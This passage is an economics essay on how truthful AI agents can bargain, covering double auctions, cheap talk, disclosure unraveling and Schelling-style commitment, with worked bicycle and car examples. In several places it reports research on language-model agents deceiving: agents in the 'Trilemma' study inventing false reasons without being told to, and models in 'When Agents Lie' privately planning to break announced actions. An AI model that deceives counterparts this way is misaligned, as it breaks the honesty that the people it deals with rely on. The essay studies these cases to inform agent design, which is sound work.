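A seller who is asking *a* considers asking slightly more. The price is an average, so each extra cent on the ask adds half a cent to every deal that still goes through, which means every deal with a bid between *a* and *H*. But the seller loses the deals with bids just above *a*, each worth *a* − *c*. The best ask balances the two effects:

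(*H* − *a*)/2 = *a* − *c*, so *a* = (2*c* + *H*)/3.

A buyer who is bidding *b* considers bidding slightly less. This saves half a cent per cent on every deal with an ask between *M* and *b*, and loses the deals with asks just below *b*, each worth *v* − *b*:

(*b* − *M*)/2 = *v* − *b*, so *b* = (2*v* + *M*)/3.

The highest bid comes from a buyer with *v* = 1, so *H* = (2 + *M*)/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with *c* = 0, so *M* = *H*/3. Together these give *H* = 3/4 and *M* = 1/4, and the equilibrium offers are

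ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* is greater than *c* by at least 1/4.

In the bicycle example, where 1 stands for $100, the seller asks $45 and the buyer bids $61.67. They trade at $53.33, so the buyer gains $26.67 and the seller gains $23.33. If the buyer had bid their full limit of $80 against the same ask, the price would have been $62.50 and the buyer would have gained only $17.50.

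Neither side has asserted anything, so even a non-deceptive agent can bid this way. Being free to lie gives an agent no advantage here, because under these rules the price depends only on the offers.

The protection depends on the rules fixing the price before either side sees the other's offer. A seller who saw the bid of $61.67 first could use the formula to work out the buyer's limit of $80, then demand $79. Sealed offers prevent this, but two agents that exchange offers in a chat window don't have that safeguard unless they agree on it first.

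### The deals that private limits destroy

Shading an offer can also prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. If the buyer's limit were $50, the bid would be $41.67 against an ask of $45, and the two would lose a surplus of $20. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no trading rules can solve this problem completely.

Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose limits are independent and private. Each limit can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. No way of bargaining can then meet all of these conditions:

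- the two trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's;
- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- each is following their own best strategy;
- no outsider adds money.

The proof uses the *revelation principle* to cover every game at once. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, including one in which the traders bluff, we can imagine a mediator who asks both traders for their limits in confidence, works out what each would have done in that game, and carries out the result. Neither trader can gain by misleading the mediator, because a profitable lie to the mediator would also have been a profitable change of strategy in the original game. The proof therefore only has to show that no such mediator can meet the conditions.

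Roughly, the mediator fails because it would have to pay out more than the deal produces. To make honesty each trader's best strategy while allowing every worthwhile deal, it has to give each trader the whole surplus, which means paying out the surplus twice. With limits uniform from 0 to 1, the shortfall averages 1/6 per pair of traders, which equals the average gains from trade when every worthwhile deal happens.

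In the uniform case, the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's half the time, by 1/3 on average, so the possible gains are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In the double auction, the two trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, which happens with probability 9/32. The gap then averages 1/2, so the expected gains are 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible gains, and the other 16 percent is lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any bargaining game yields larger expected gains when limits are distributed this way and the traders are free to walk away.

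The missing 16 percent is lost because the traders' limits are private, whether or not the traders are honest. Lying freely can't recover it, and agents that never lie can reach the same 84 percent by shading their offers. If both traders were somehow unable to misreport their limits and had agreed to reveal them and split the difference, they would make every worthwhile trade.

The theorem also requires limits that can take any value in a range. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens, and each side only has to say yes or no.

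A neutral mediator could help a truthful agent. For the bicycle, the mediator would require a gap of at least $25 and set the price at (80 + 30 + 50)/3 = $53.33, the same as in the double auction. The buyer's agent would lose nothing by reporting 80 truthfully, but it would have to trust the mediator to keep the number secret and stick to the formula. A broker seeking its own profit would allow trade only if the gap were at least $50.

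Some real bargainers do better than the theory allows. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that people who could talk before a double auction captured more than the theoretical maximum, especially if they met face to face. Farrell and Rabin read an earlier version of that work as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would pay. Language models have also traded more often than theory would suggest, without being able to make any claims. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, restricted two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, to making offers, accepting, rejecting and ending the conversation. The two copies traded in around 92 percent of cases, against an upper bound of around 74 percent in related theoretical models. The comparison is loose because no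 existing theory matched the set-up.

### When talk is worth something

Talk can carry information when the two sides want partly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin use another version of Sally's job to explain the classic model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her ability somewhat, because that would raise her pay, but not so much that she ends up with work she can't do. If she could name any figure, she would inflate it and Rayco would discount it. If she can only choose between descriptions such as "fairly able" and "very able", the higher one may exaggerate her ability too much to benefit her. Vague talk can therefore be honest even when precise talk would be inflated. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the vaguer the talk has to be.

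A buyer haggling over a price has no such reason for restraint and wants the seller to believe that its limit is the lowest that still produces a sale. But both sides want a deal, and Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, built an equilibrium on that common interest. In their model, before a double auction, the buyer and seller each say, in effect, whether they are keen to trade. Saying "not keen" gets a party a better price than saying "keen", but makes a deal less likely and may end the negotiation.

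An invented example shows why nobody lies. The buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Buyers with limits of at least 70 say they are keen, as do sellers with limits of 30 or less. Both sides expect a particular price for each pair of statements, and each side submits that price if it is within its own limit.

| Buyer says | Seller says | Price |
|---|---|---|
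| Keen | Keen | 50 |
| Keen | Not keen | 60 |
| Not keen | Keen | 40 |
| Not keen | Not keen | No deal |

A buyer with a limit of 80 who says "keen" has a 30 percent chance of meeting a keen seller and gaining 30, and another 30 percent chance of meeting a seller who isn't keen but will accept 60, for a gain of 20. The average gain is 9 + 6 = 15. Saying "not keen" gives a 30 percent chance of gaining 40, or 12 on average, so this buyer does better by telling the truth. So does a buyer with a limit of 60, for whom "keen" is worth 3 on average and "not keen" is worth 6. The two replies are worth the same at a limit of exactly 70.

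A truthful agent can play this equilibrium. It honestly says that it is keen and does as well as an agent that could have lied. If a buyer with a limit of 80 stays silent and the seller takes that to mean "not keen", the buyer gets 12 instead of 15. Saying "keen" reveals that the limit is at least 70, but not that it is 80.

However, this honesty depends on both sides giving up after two "not keen" replies, even when a deal is possible, as it is between a buyer with a limit of 60 and a seller with a limit of 40. If they tried again instead, saying "not keen" would carry no risk and everyone would say it. Software agents that can easily reopen a negotiation may find it hard to convince each other that they will give up.

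The equilibrium also fails if the seller can reply with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller with a limit of 30 would then charge keen buyers 70 and the others 50, so no buyer would admit to being keen. Talk also doesn't raise the average combined gain above Myerson and Satterthwaite's maximum. The gain in the example is $13.50, compared with $14.06 for the double auction without talk and $12.50 if the two could trade only at a fixed price of 50. Talk may help traders reach the maximum under other beliefs about the limits. *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* confirms, for a large class of beliefs, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's conjecture that a double auction with talk beforehand can reach it.

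Online sellers seem to make a similar trade-off between price and the chance of a sale. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will cut the price for a quick sale. A truthful agent could send this signal too.

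Talking about something other than the limit can be even more useful. In an example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a dealer has one car, which cost $30. It is either red or blue, and the buyer doesn't yet know which. Half of all buyers are "sticklers", who would pay $40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for one in the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who would pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. The two colours are equally popular.

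If nobody talks, the dealer charges $46 and loses the sticklers. If a buyer first says "I prefer red" and the car is red, the dealer drops the price to $40 to avoid losing a buyer who might be a stickler. If the car is blue, the price stays at $46. On average the dealer's profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's surplus from 50 cents to $2, and no buyer does better by naming the wrong colour. A truthful agent should therefore be willing to discuss colour but not its limit.

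An agent that is buying shouldn't say too much about its tastes. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2014) models a buyer who describes what they want before the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. More detail gets the buyer a better-fitting product but also a higher price, so the buyer does best with the vaguest description that still leads to a sale.

### Markets where some traders tell the truth

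Most of these models assume that anyone who could profit from a lie will tell it. René Saran dropped that assumption in *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (2011). His naive traders report their true limits when questioned, and in an auction they bid or ask exactly those limits. They are much more accommodating than a truthful agent, which may refuse to answer and may bid below its limit.

The double auction shows how much that difference is worth. Suppose the seller knows that the bicycle buyer always bids the full limit. The highest possible bid is now $100 instead of $75, so the seller raises the ask from $45 to $53.33. The price is then $66.67 and the buyer gains $13.33, half as much as with a shaded bid. Averaged over all limits from $0 to $100, the naive buyer gains $3.70 and the seller $11.11, whereas two strategic traders would gain $7.03 each. The total surplus is higher with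 a naive buyer, but the seller's gain rises by more than the total does, so the buyer is worse off.

Saran found that a market designer could go further by using the naive traders' gains to subsidise extra trades between strategic ones. Maximising surplus requires taking all of the naive traders' gains. If the rules are fixed, naive traders have an ambiguous effect on total surplus. Possajennikov and Saran (2023) explain that naive traders help directly, because they never block a worthwhile deal by shading, but that strategic traders may respond by shading either more or less.

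Naive traders have a clearer effect on the total gains from trade when traders can talk before a double auction. Saran (2012), in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, showed that having some naive traders raises efficiency and leads strategic traders to misrepresent their limits less. The naive traders may not share in the benefit.

A second invented example shows how honest buyers can make lying profitable for others. The seller's limit is $30, and of 100 buyers, half have a limit of $50 and half have a limit of $80. With no information, the seller charges $80 and earns $2,500, a profit of $50 on each of 50 sales. Charging $50 would earn only $2,000, a profit of $20 on each of 100 sales.

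Now suppose that half of the buyers with a limit of 80 admit it, while the other 25 say "50". The seller hears "50" from 75 people, of whom 50 are telling the truth. Charging these people 50 earns $1,500 and charging them 80 earns $1,250, so the seller charges 50 despite knowing that some of them are lying. The liars gain $30 each, the honest buyers with a limit of 80 gain nothing, and the seller's total rises to $2,750. The seller will charge 50 to everyone who says "50" as long as at least a third of the buyers with a limit of 80 are honest.

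In this market, silence does worse than lying. If truthful agents refuse to answer whichever limit they have, the seller knows no more about them than about buyers in general and charges them 80. A truthful agent with a limit of 80 then gains nothing, while a liar with the same limit gains 30. But the liars' gain depends on honest buyers answering. If every honest buyer refused, the buyers still saying "50" would again be an even mix of the two limits, and the seller would go back to charging them 80.

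## Disclosure theory when the agent is known to be truthful: what refusal gives away

An agent that everyone knows to be truthful can prove its limit by stating it. This helps when the agent wants the counterpart to know its limit, but it also means that the counterpart will look for a reason when the agent refuses to answer. The cheap-talk result that silence does as well as lying assumes that nobody would believe a statement about a limit.

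### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose the truthful agent is now selling. Its principal's cost is equally likely to be $20, $40, $60 or $80, and this is also the lowest price the principal will accept. The buyer values the item at $100, which both sides know. They always settle halfway between $100 and the cost the buyer expects, so the agent wants the buyer to think the cost is high.

If no agent reveals its cost, the buyer expects the average cost of 50 and offers 75. An agent with a cost of 80 would lose money selling at that price, but if it states its cost, the buyer raises the offer to 90. Once agents with a cost of 80 state it, the buyer knows that a silent agent's cost is at most 60 and offers less.

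| Costs of the agents that stay silent | Cost the buyer expects | Price after silence | Who does better by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 75 | Cost 80 (price 90) and cost 60 (price 80) |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 70 | Cost 60 (price 80) |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 65 | Cost 40 (price 70) |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | Nobody |

This is called unraveling. A principal with a cost of $20 gets $60 whether its agent answers or refuses, so refusing protects nothing. If the buyer thought all agents were liars and ignored them, that principal would get $75. Being known as truthful costs it $15, but earns a principal with a cost of $60 an extra $5 and lets one with a cost of $80 make a sale. The four prices under disclosure average $75 because the buyer's guess about silent agents was right on average.

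The argument dates from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), which imagines a seller with a box that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can say nothing, which Grossman counts as truthful, or say something vague. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The buyer can work this out without having dealt with the seller before, but must understand what the seller wants. In the example above, an agent that says "My cost is at least 40" would get 70, the same as if it had said "My cost is 40".

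Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal but not misreport them. If the buyer always acts on what a report implies, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom notes that this result requires the buyer to be able to check both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know". When the buyer has time for only a few of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and withholds the rest.

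*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies the same assumption to software by modeling AI agents that can hide a capability they have but can't fake one they lack. A truthful agent whose cost is 20 can likewise hide that limit but can't claim that its cost is 80.

### Agents that were never going to answer

Silence is less damaging if it could have an innocent cause. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, the buyer can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to report. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that this model is equivalent to one in which disclosure is free for some parties and infinitely expensive for the rest. An agent whose principal has forbidden it ever to discuss costs is in the second group.

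Suppose half the selling agents are bound in this way, whatever their costs, and the buyer can't tell which. Take eight agents, one bound and one free at each cost. The free agents with costs of 60 and 80 speak. The silent agents are then the four bound ones, with costs of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the free ones with costs of 20 and 40. Their average cost is 260/6, or about 43.33, so the buyer offers

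(100 + 43.33)/2 ≈ 71.67.

An agent that is free to answer stays silent if its cost is $40, because answering would get it only $70, but answers if its cost is $60, because it would then get $80. Unraveling therefore stops halfway, and an agent with a cost of $20 gets $11.67 more than it would if every agent were free to answer.

Bound agents with high costs lose from this protection. At a price of $71.67, the agent with a cost of $60 gets $8.33 less than if it could speak, and the one with a cost of $80 can't sell. The protection also shrinks as the share of bound agents falls. If only one in ten is bound, the silent price is about $64.60. An agent with a cost of $40 will keep quiet only if at least a third are bound.

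Truthfulness creates a further problem, because a bound agent could say, "I'm not allowed to discuss costs, whatever they are." The buyer would believe it, expect the average cost of 50 and offer 75, which is better for the agent than 71.67. A free agent can't say this without lying, so the buyer would know that the remaining silent agents had chosen silence, and would offer them 60. Bertomeu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a party can't separately reveal its reason for not disclosing. To match this assumption, real agents would need an instruction not to say why they refuse.

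### When speaking has a price

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 gave a different reason for silence. Disclosure itself may be costly, because the discloser may have to pay for an audit or may suffer when competitors and other customers learn the figure.

Suppose an agent's principal must pay $6 to reveal the cost in the four-cost example. If the buyer believes that agents with costs of 20 and 40 stay silent, it offers silent agents 65. The agent with a cost of 40 could get 70 by speaking, but would keep only 64 after the $6, so it stays silent. If the buyer instead believes that only agents with a cost of 20 stay silent, it offers silent agents 60, and the agent with a cost of 40 speaks because it would keep 64. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, and Bertomeu and colleagues find that such models often have both kinds of equilibrium. They favour the one with the higher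 price for silent agents, because the silent party could give the other side a sensible explanation for its silence.

If the fee is only $4, everyone with a cost above 20 discloses, because 70 − 4 is more than 65. A disclosure cost therefore does not always protect a silent party, a point Bertomeu and colleagues make about markets in which very bad outcomes are common. Whether a small fee is enough depends on how different neighbouring cases are. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the hidden fact is the age of a piece of information. The difference in value between one age and the next keeps shrinking as the information ages, so even a tiny fee leaves some of the stalest information undisclosed.

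A truthful agent whose word is trusted doesn't need its claims audited, so it has one less reason to stay silent. It may still withhold information because the next buyer could learn what it told this one. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes two AI agents negotiating inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that deletes everything they disclosed if they fail to agree. Because this makes disclosure safer, it also makes a refusal harder to explain innocently.

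### Would anyone keep to a policy of refusal?

If every agent refused to answer, whether its cost was high or low (a practice called glomarisation), the buyer would learn nothing from a refusal. The table shows what each principal would gain.

| Principal's cost | All agents disclose | All refuse, buyer offers 75 | All refuse, buyer offers 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
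| 60 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 (no sale) | 0 (no sale) |
| Average | 25 | 26.25 | 22.50 |

The last column is for a shrewder buyer, who realises that a seller with a cost of 80 won't accept 75. The buyer then considers only the other three costs, which average 40.

Principals with costs of 60 and 80 would abandon the policy as soon as they learned their costs, and the silent price would then drop to 65, so the policy can survive only if something stops them from leaving. A developer could build the refusal into its agents, but high-cost principals could then tell the buyer their costs themselves or hire an agent that discloses them. Mostly low-cost principals would stay with the silent agent, and buyers would learn to treat the choice of that agent as a sign of a low cost.

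A firm that sells many items with different costs has a better reason to refuse disclosure consistently, because some of its sales gain from secrecy while others lose. But in this example it gains at most $1.25 per sale on average, and loses $2.50 if buyers are shrewd. When the price depends on the buyer's estimate in this simple way, secrecy mostly moves money from the firm's high-cost sales to its low-cost ones.

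It is also unclear whether AI agents would keep refusing under pressure. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divided up tasks for four employees. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment, and wanted this kept quiet. Another agent kept asking for "the actual obstacle". The two agents could have kept claiming the other task without giving a reason, but this risked leaving the work unassigned.

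Of the 135 agents on open-weight models that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Nobody had told them to deceive. Agents that avoided deception commonly withheld the reason at first, then revealed it when pressed. Stronger confidentiality instructions cut the disclosure rate from 71 percent to 29 percent and then to 1 percent. These agents were arguing about work rather than money, but a buyer who keeps asking "Why won't you tell me?" applies much the same pressure. A principal who wants uniform refusal should probably ask for it explicitly and also forbid invented excuses.

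### A counterpart that names the price

Unraveling depends on the price rising a little whenever the buyer's estimate of the cost rises. A seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer doesn't set prices that way. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies a buyer who can reveal true information to such a seller before the seller names a price. In its main example, rescaled to dollars, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the seller has no costs. If the buyer says nothing, the seller charges $50.

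Suppose first that the buyer can only reveal the exact value or stay silent. A buyer who reveals a value of 80 pays 80 and gains nothing, and a buyer who reveals a value of 30 also gains nothing. So when all buyers are silent, none has a reason to reveal a value, whereas in the halfway example the high-cost sellers revealed their costs at once.

Another equilibrium is bad for buyers. The seller assumes that a silent buyer's value is 100 and charges 100, so buyers lose nothing by revealing their values, and the seller takes the whole surplus. Ali and colleagues show that with all-or-nothing disclosure, no equilibrium makes any buyer better off than if disclosure were impossible. Buyers whose values are above the price charged to silent buyers always stay silent, since revealing would leave them with no surplus, so the seller never gains by charging silent buyers less than 50.

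A few agents with a firm policy of refusal would rule out the bad equilibrium. Suppose one buyer in a hundred refuses to answer whatever their value. If all the others reveal theirs, the silent buyers are a fair sample of the market, and the seller's best price for them is 50. Every buyer with a value above 50 does better by joining them, and 50 remains the best price after they join. In the halfway example, one bound agent in a hundred would raise the price for silent buyers only from 60 to about 60.58.

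An agent loses a lot by stating its exact limit to a counterpart that can exploit it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain for individual users, includes a simple rule-based agent that never discloses its limit. It scored an average of 0.70 on the benchmark's surplus scale. When the same agent stated its limit in one added sentence, with nothing else changed, every agreement landed exactly on the limit and the score fell to zero.

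### What "below 50" is worth

Buyers do better if they can reveal part of the truth. Suppose a buyer can credibly say "My value is below 50." The seller now thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, so the most profitable price is 25. A buyer with a value of 40, who would not have bought at the earlier price of 50, now gains 15.

Silent buyers still pay 50. The seller infers that their values lie between 50 and 100, but raising the price above 50 would lose more revenue from missed sales than it gained from the remaining buyers. A buyer with a value of 80 therefore gains 30, as before. Those with values below 25 can say so and pay 12.50, and the same halving continues for lower values. Ali and colleagues call this "Zeno's Partition", after the paradox in which a traveller must always cover half the remaining distance first. It raises the buyer's average gain from 12.50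 to 16.67 and the seller's from 25 to 33.33, because every buyer now buys.

A buyer with a value of 60 might say "below 70". But a buyer with a value under 50 would have said "below 50", so the seller concludes that the value is between 50 and 70 and charges 50, the same price as if the buyer had stayed silent. Unraveling doesn't start because a buyer with a value of exactly 50 wouldn't get a lower price by proving it. The seller would also charge 50 to a buyer whose value could be anything from 50 to 100.

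A known liar can't use any of this, because the seller treats "below 50" as cheap talk and still charges 50.

The same reasoning applies to the bicycle, where the seller's limit is $30 and buyers' limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Silent buyers pay $65. An agent with a limit of $50 can truthfully say "below $65", which lowers the price to $47.50 and gains its principal $2.50 instead of nothing. An agent with a limit of $80 refuses to answer, pays $65 and gains $15, the same as if nobody had trusted it. If all buyers use truthful agents that divide up the range in this way, they gain $8.17 on average, compared with $6.13 if all use known liars, so the freedom to lie puts the principal at a disadvantage.

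This good result isn't guaranteed, because the bad equilibrium remains possible when there are no uniform refusers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that buyers therefore need some coordination over which groups to form. They suggest that a platform could confirm that a buyer's details fall within some range without revealing more. Their equilibrium also holds if some buyers can't prove anything. Those buyers pay 50, like the silent ones, so disclosure by trusted agents doesn't make an untrusted agent worse off.

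Competition between sellers makes even all-or-nothing disclosure useful. In another of Ali and colleagues' examples, two firms sell rival products and each would charge 2 if it knew nothing about the buyer's tastes. A buyer who strongly prefers one firm proves this to the other, which cuts its price to zero to have any chance of a sale. The preferred firm is told nothing and correctly infers a strong preference from the buyer's silence, but it charges only 1 because its rival's price is zero. A truthful agent with two sellers to choose from can do the same by disclosing its preference only to the seller it likes less.

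### Between cheap talk and proof

Most counterparts will be unsure how honest an agent is. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives the speaker a cost of lying that grows with the size of the lie. The cost may come from possible penalties, the trouble of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. The model ranges from cheap talk, when lying has no cost, to complete truthfulness, as the cost grows without limit.

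In between, almost everyone exaggerates and the listener allows for it. In Kartik's worked example, the truth *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The speaker would like the listener's estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount *b*, and the cost of a lie is *k* times the square of the exaggeration. Speakers with low values of *t* make a claim *r* that satisfies

e^(−*kr*/*b*) = 1 − (*k*/*b*)(*r* − *t*),

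and all speakers above some cutoff make the highest possible claim.

Suppose the speakers are sellers with costs from $0 to $100, with *b* = 1 and *k* = 2. A seller whose cost is $30 then claims about $67, and the buyer correctly infers a cost of $30. Sellers with costs above about $35 all claim $100, and the buyer estimates their average cost at about $68. If a truthful agent with a cost of $67 enters this market and states its cost, the buyer infers a cost of about $30. An agent that is honest but not known to be honest can therefore do much worse than a moderate liar, because the buyer corrects for an exaggeration the agent didn't make.

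Refusing may not help, even when the buyer isn't certain that the agent is honest. Kartik extends the model to let the speaker stay silent at no cost. At every level of lying cost, he finds an equilibrium in which the listener takes silence as the worst possible news. Nobody gains by staying silent in this equilibrium, because telling the truth is also free and never gets a worse response. But the equilibrium has no agents like Dye's, which would have refused whatever their costs.

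People do seem to behave as if lying makes them worse off. In an experiment by De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders with private information could send free messages, destroy some of their own money to make a message more convincing, or do both. They preferred free messages, and destroyed money mainly when their interests were further from the receiver's. Kartik's model fitted the results best.

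### How a counterpart could know

Grossman's sellers are believable because a buyer can check their claims after the sale and collect on a guarantee. A buyer can easily check a box of apples this way, but usually can't learn a seller's reservation price by inspecting the goods. A firm using an AI agent could promise to compensate the buyer if an auditor finds a lower cost in the log of the principal's instructions than the agent stated. The buyer would have to trust the auditor and the log, but not the agent.

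A record of honesty in one setting is limited evidence of honesty in another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading language models played six repeated games in which they planned privately, announced an action and then acted. The same model could be fully honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so an agent that has never lied about delivery dates may still lie about prices. Where deception was most common, the model's private plan already contained the deviation more than 90 percent of the time. The models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding or as cheap talk, so even a truthful agent may meet a counterpart that ignores what it says.

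Tests designed to tempt a model are more informative. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives a model a true number and a payoff that is highest when the listener's estimate differs from the true number by a set amount. The model writes its message under a prompt that is neutral, tells it to maximise its own payoff, or stresses honesty. The different prompts reflect a difficulty in relying on such tests, because the principal writes the agent's prompt and the counterpart normally doesn't see it. A buyer needs to know how the model behaves under the instructions it has actually received, or that it stays honest under any instructions.

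The negotiators could also have a third party confirm a limited fact. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes such a condition in its bargaining experiments with language models. A verifier tells an agent that a mutually profitable price exists but does not reveal the other side's exact limit. That would reassure a bicycle seller that the talks are worth continuing without revealing whether the buyer's limit is 40 or 80.

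A truthful agent can report only what it believes. A principal with a cost of $20 could tell its agent that the cost is $80, and the agent would pass this on in good faith and get $90 from a buyer who trusted it. Dees and Cramton raised the same worry about clients who write a false limit in a letter to their lawyer. But the agent will also act on the false figure. If a buyer will pay at most $75, the agent will refuse a sale that would have earned its principal up to $55.

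## Commitment theory: binding oneself instead of making claims

Withholding all or part of a limit does not change it. A negotiator can instead make a commitment, which removes or penalises some of its own later choices, and then truthfully say what it has done. The economist Thomas Schelling built his theory of bargaining on this idea. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, but not the book itself.

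### Making it true

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, asks how a buyer could convince a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. True statements are usually easier to prove than false ones, so Schelling's answer is to "make it true". The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001, so he would rather walk away. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

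The bicycle buyer, whose limit is $80, can do the same at $45. The penalty has to exceed $35, the difference between the two prices. With a penalty of $40, a price of $46 would cost the buyer $86, so "I will not pay more than $45" is true and a truthful agent may say it. "The bicycle is only worth $45 to me" is still false, because the buyer's limit is still $80.

A penalty that is too small doesn't help the buyer. If it is $20, the buyer would still rather pay $59 plus the penalty than go without the bicycle. A seller who knows this demands $59. The buyer gains one dollar, the same as with no bet, and the third party gets the $20.

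Commitment doesn't depend on secrecy. Schelling distinguishes deceiving someone about the facts from being firmly resolved when both sides know all the facts. The seller may know that the bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and still have to accept $45. Commitment can therefore protect an agent whose limit has leaked, which refusal and silence can't do. A non-deceptive agent may use it because it leaves the seller with no false beliefs.

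Schelling also saw how a seller might undo the bet. The third party collects nothing if the bicycle sells for $45, so the seller can offer that person $5 to release the buyer and then demand $79. A penalty that destroys the money is safer because the seller has nobody to bribe. Betting with many people is also safer if tracking them all down would cost the seller too much.

A negotiator can also bind itself by staking its reputation on a price, as a union does when it has to bargain with other employers who would notice if it backed down. A firm whose agents buy thousands of bicycles is in a similar position. But this works only if outsiders learn both the announced price and the final one, and no outsider sees a private chat between two agents. Schelling thought a commitment also needed a rationale, since it is hard to believe that anyone would hold out for exactly $2.07½ an hour. "I never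 pay more than the average of the last ten sales" is easier to believe than "I will not pay more than $45.17", even if that average is $45.17.

The seller may look for a loophole in the buyer's commitment. It could offer the bicycle for $45 and the lock for another $20, so that the buyer technically keeps its word. Schelling points out that such a loophole weakens the commitment from the start. An agent that means to pay no more than $45 in total should say that the limit includes the lock.

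### When an agent's word is binding

Schelling imagines a country where everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there can say "$16,000, cross my heart", and the seller knows the offer is final without the buyer having to back it with a bet. If the phrase binds only the members of one cult, and everyone knows who they are, the members have the advantage, because when an outsider says "$19,000", the other side assumes he is only bargaining.

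An agent known to be truthful is much like a member of the cult. Suppose it tells the seller, "I will stop at 45." The seller believes it and sells at $45, so the agent's principal, the buyer, gains $35. If a known liar says the same thing, the seller ignores it and charges the $65 it would have charged anyway, so the buyer gains $15. In this case the ban on lying makes the buyer $20 better off.

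Truthfulness, however, covers only what the agent believes when it speaks. An agent might sincerely intend to stop at $45, hear the seller refuse, and realize that paying $50 is better than not getting the bicycle. If it then pays $50, it has changed its mind but hasn't lied. A capable agent will foresee this, and if it knows it would reconsider, it can't truthfully say that it won't. It can say so truthfully only if it is already committed to the $45 limit, and being honest doesn't create that commitment.

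A commitment comes from a disposition to keep to an announcement even when breaking it would be more profitable. Evans and colleagues' standard for truthful AI, which counts broken promises as violations, comes close to requiring this disposition. An agent that has it binds itself by speaking. It must be careful about what it announces, because it will sometimes have to walk away from a bicycle it could have bought for $50.

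The agent's word also doesn't bind the principal, who can dismiss an agent that has bound itself and send another with $60 to spend. In one of Schelling's examples, a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, so the seller gains nothing by waiting. But a principal with a phone can approve a higher price in seconds. The seller should therefore want a statement covering both, such as "Neither I nor my principal will pay more than $45", which a truthful agent usually doesn't know enough to make.

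The seller also has to see the commitment clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose the seller is sure that buyers always bind themselves, and checks a record that is occasionally wrong. If the record shows that this buyer isn't bound, the seller assumes an error and sells at $45 anyway. But then the buyer has no reason to bind itself, so the seller was wrong to be sure. The result is probably too pessimistic in practice, since real sellers are rarely so certain in advance and would give the record some weight.

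### What a firm price costs

A buyer that commits to $45 loses the deal with every seller whose limit is higher. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $80 meets 100 sellers whose limits are evenly spread from $0 to $100. Eighty of the possible deals are worth making. The table compares the commitment with the silent buyer and the sealed offers from the earlier models, in which sellers think buyers' limits are spread over the same range.

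| What the buyer does | Deals out of 100 | Buyer's average gain per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, and the seller names the price | 60 | $9.00 |
| Exchanges sealed offers with the seller | 55 | $15.13 |
| Commits to $45, and the seller knows it | 45 | $15.75 |
| Commits to $40, and the seller knows it | 40 | $16.00 |
| Commits to $45, and the seller doesn't know it | 0 | $0.00 |

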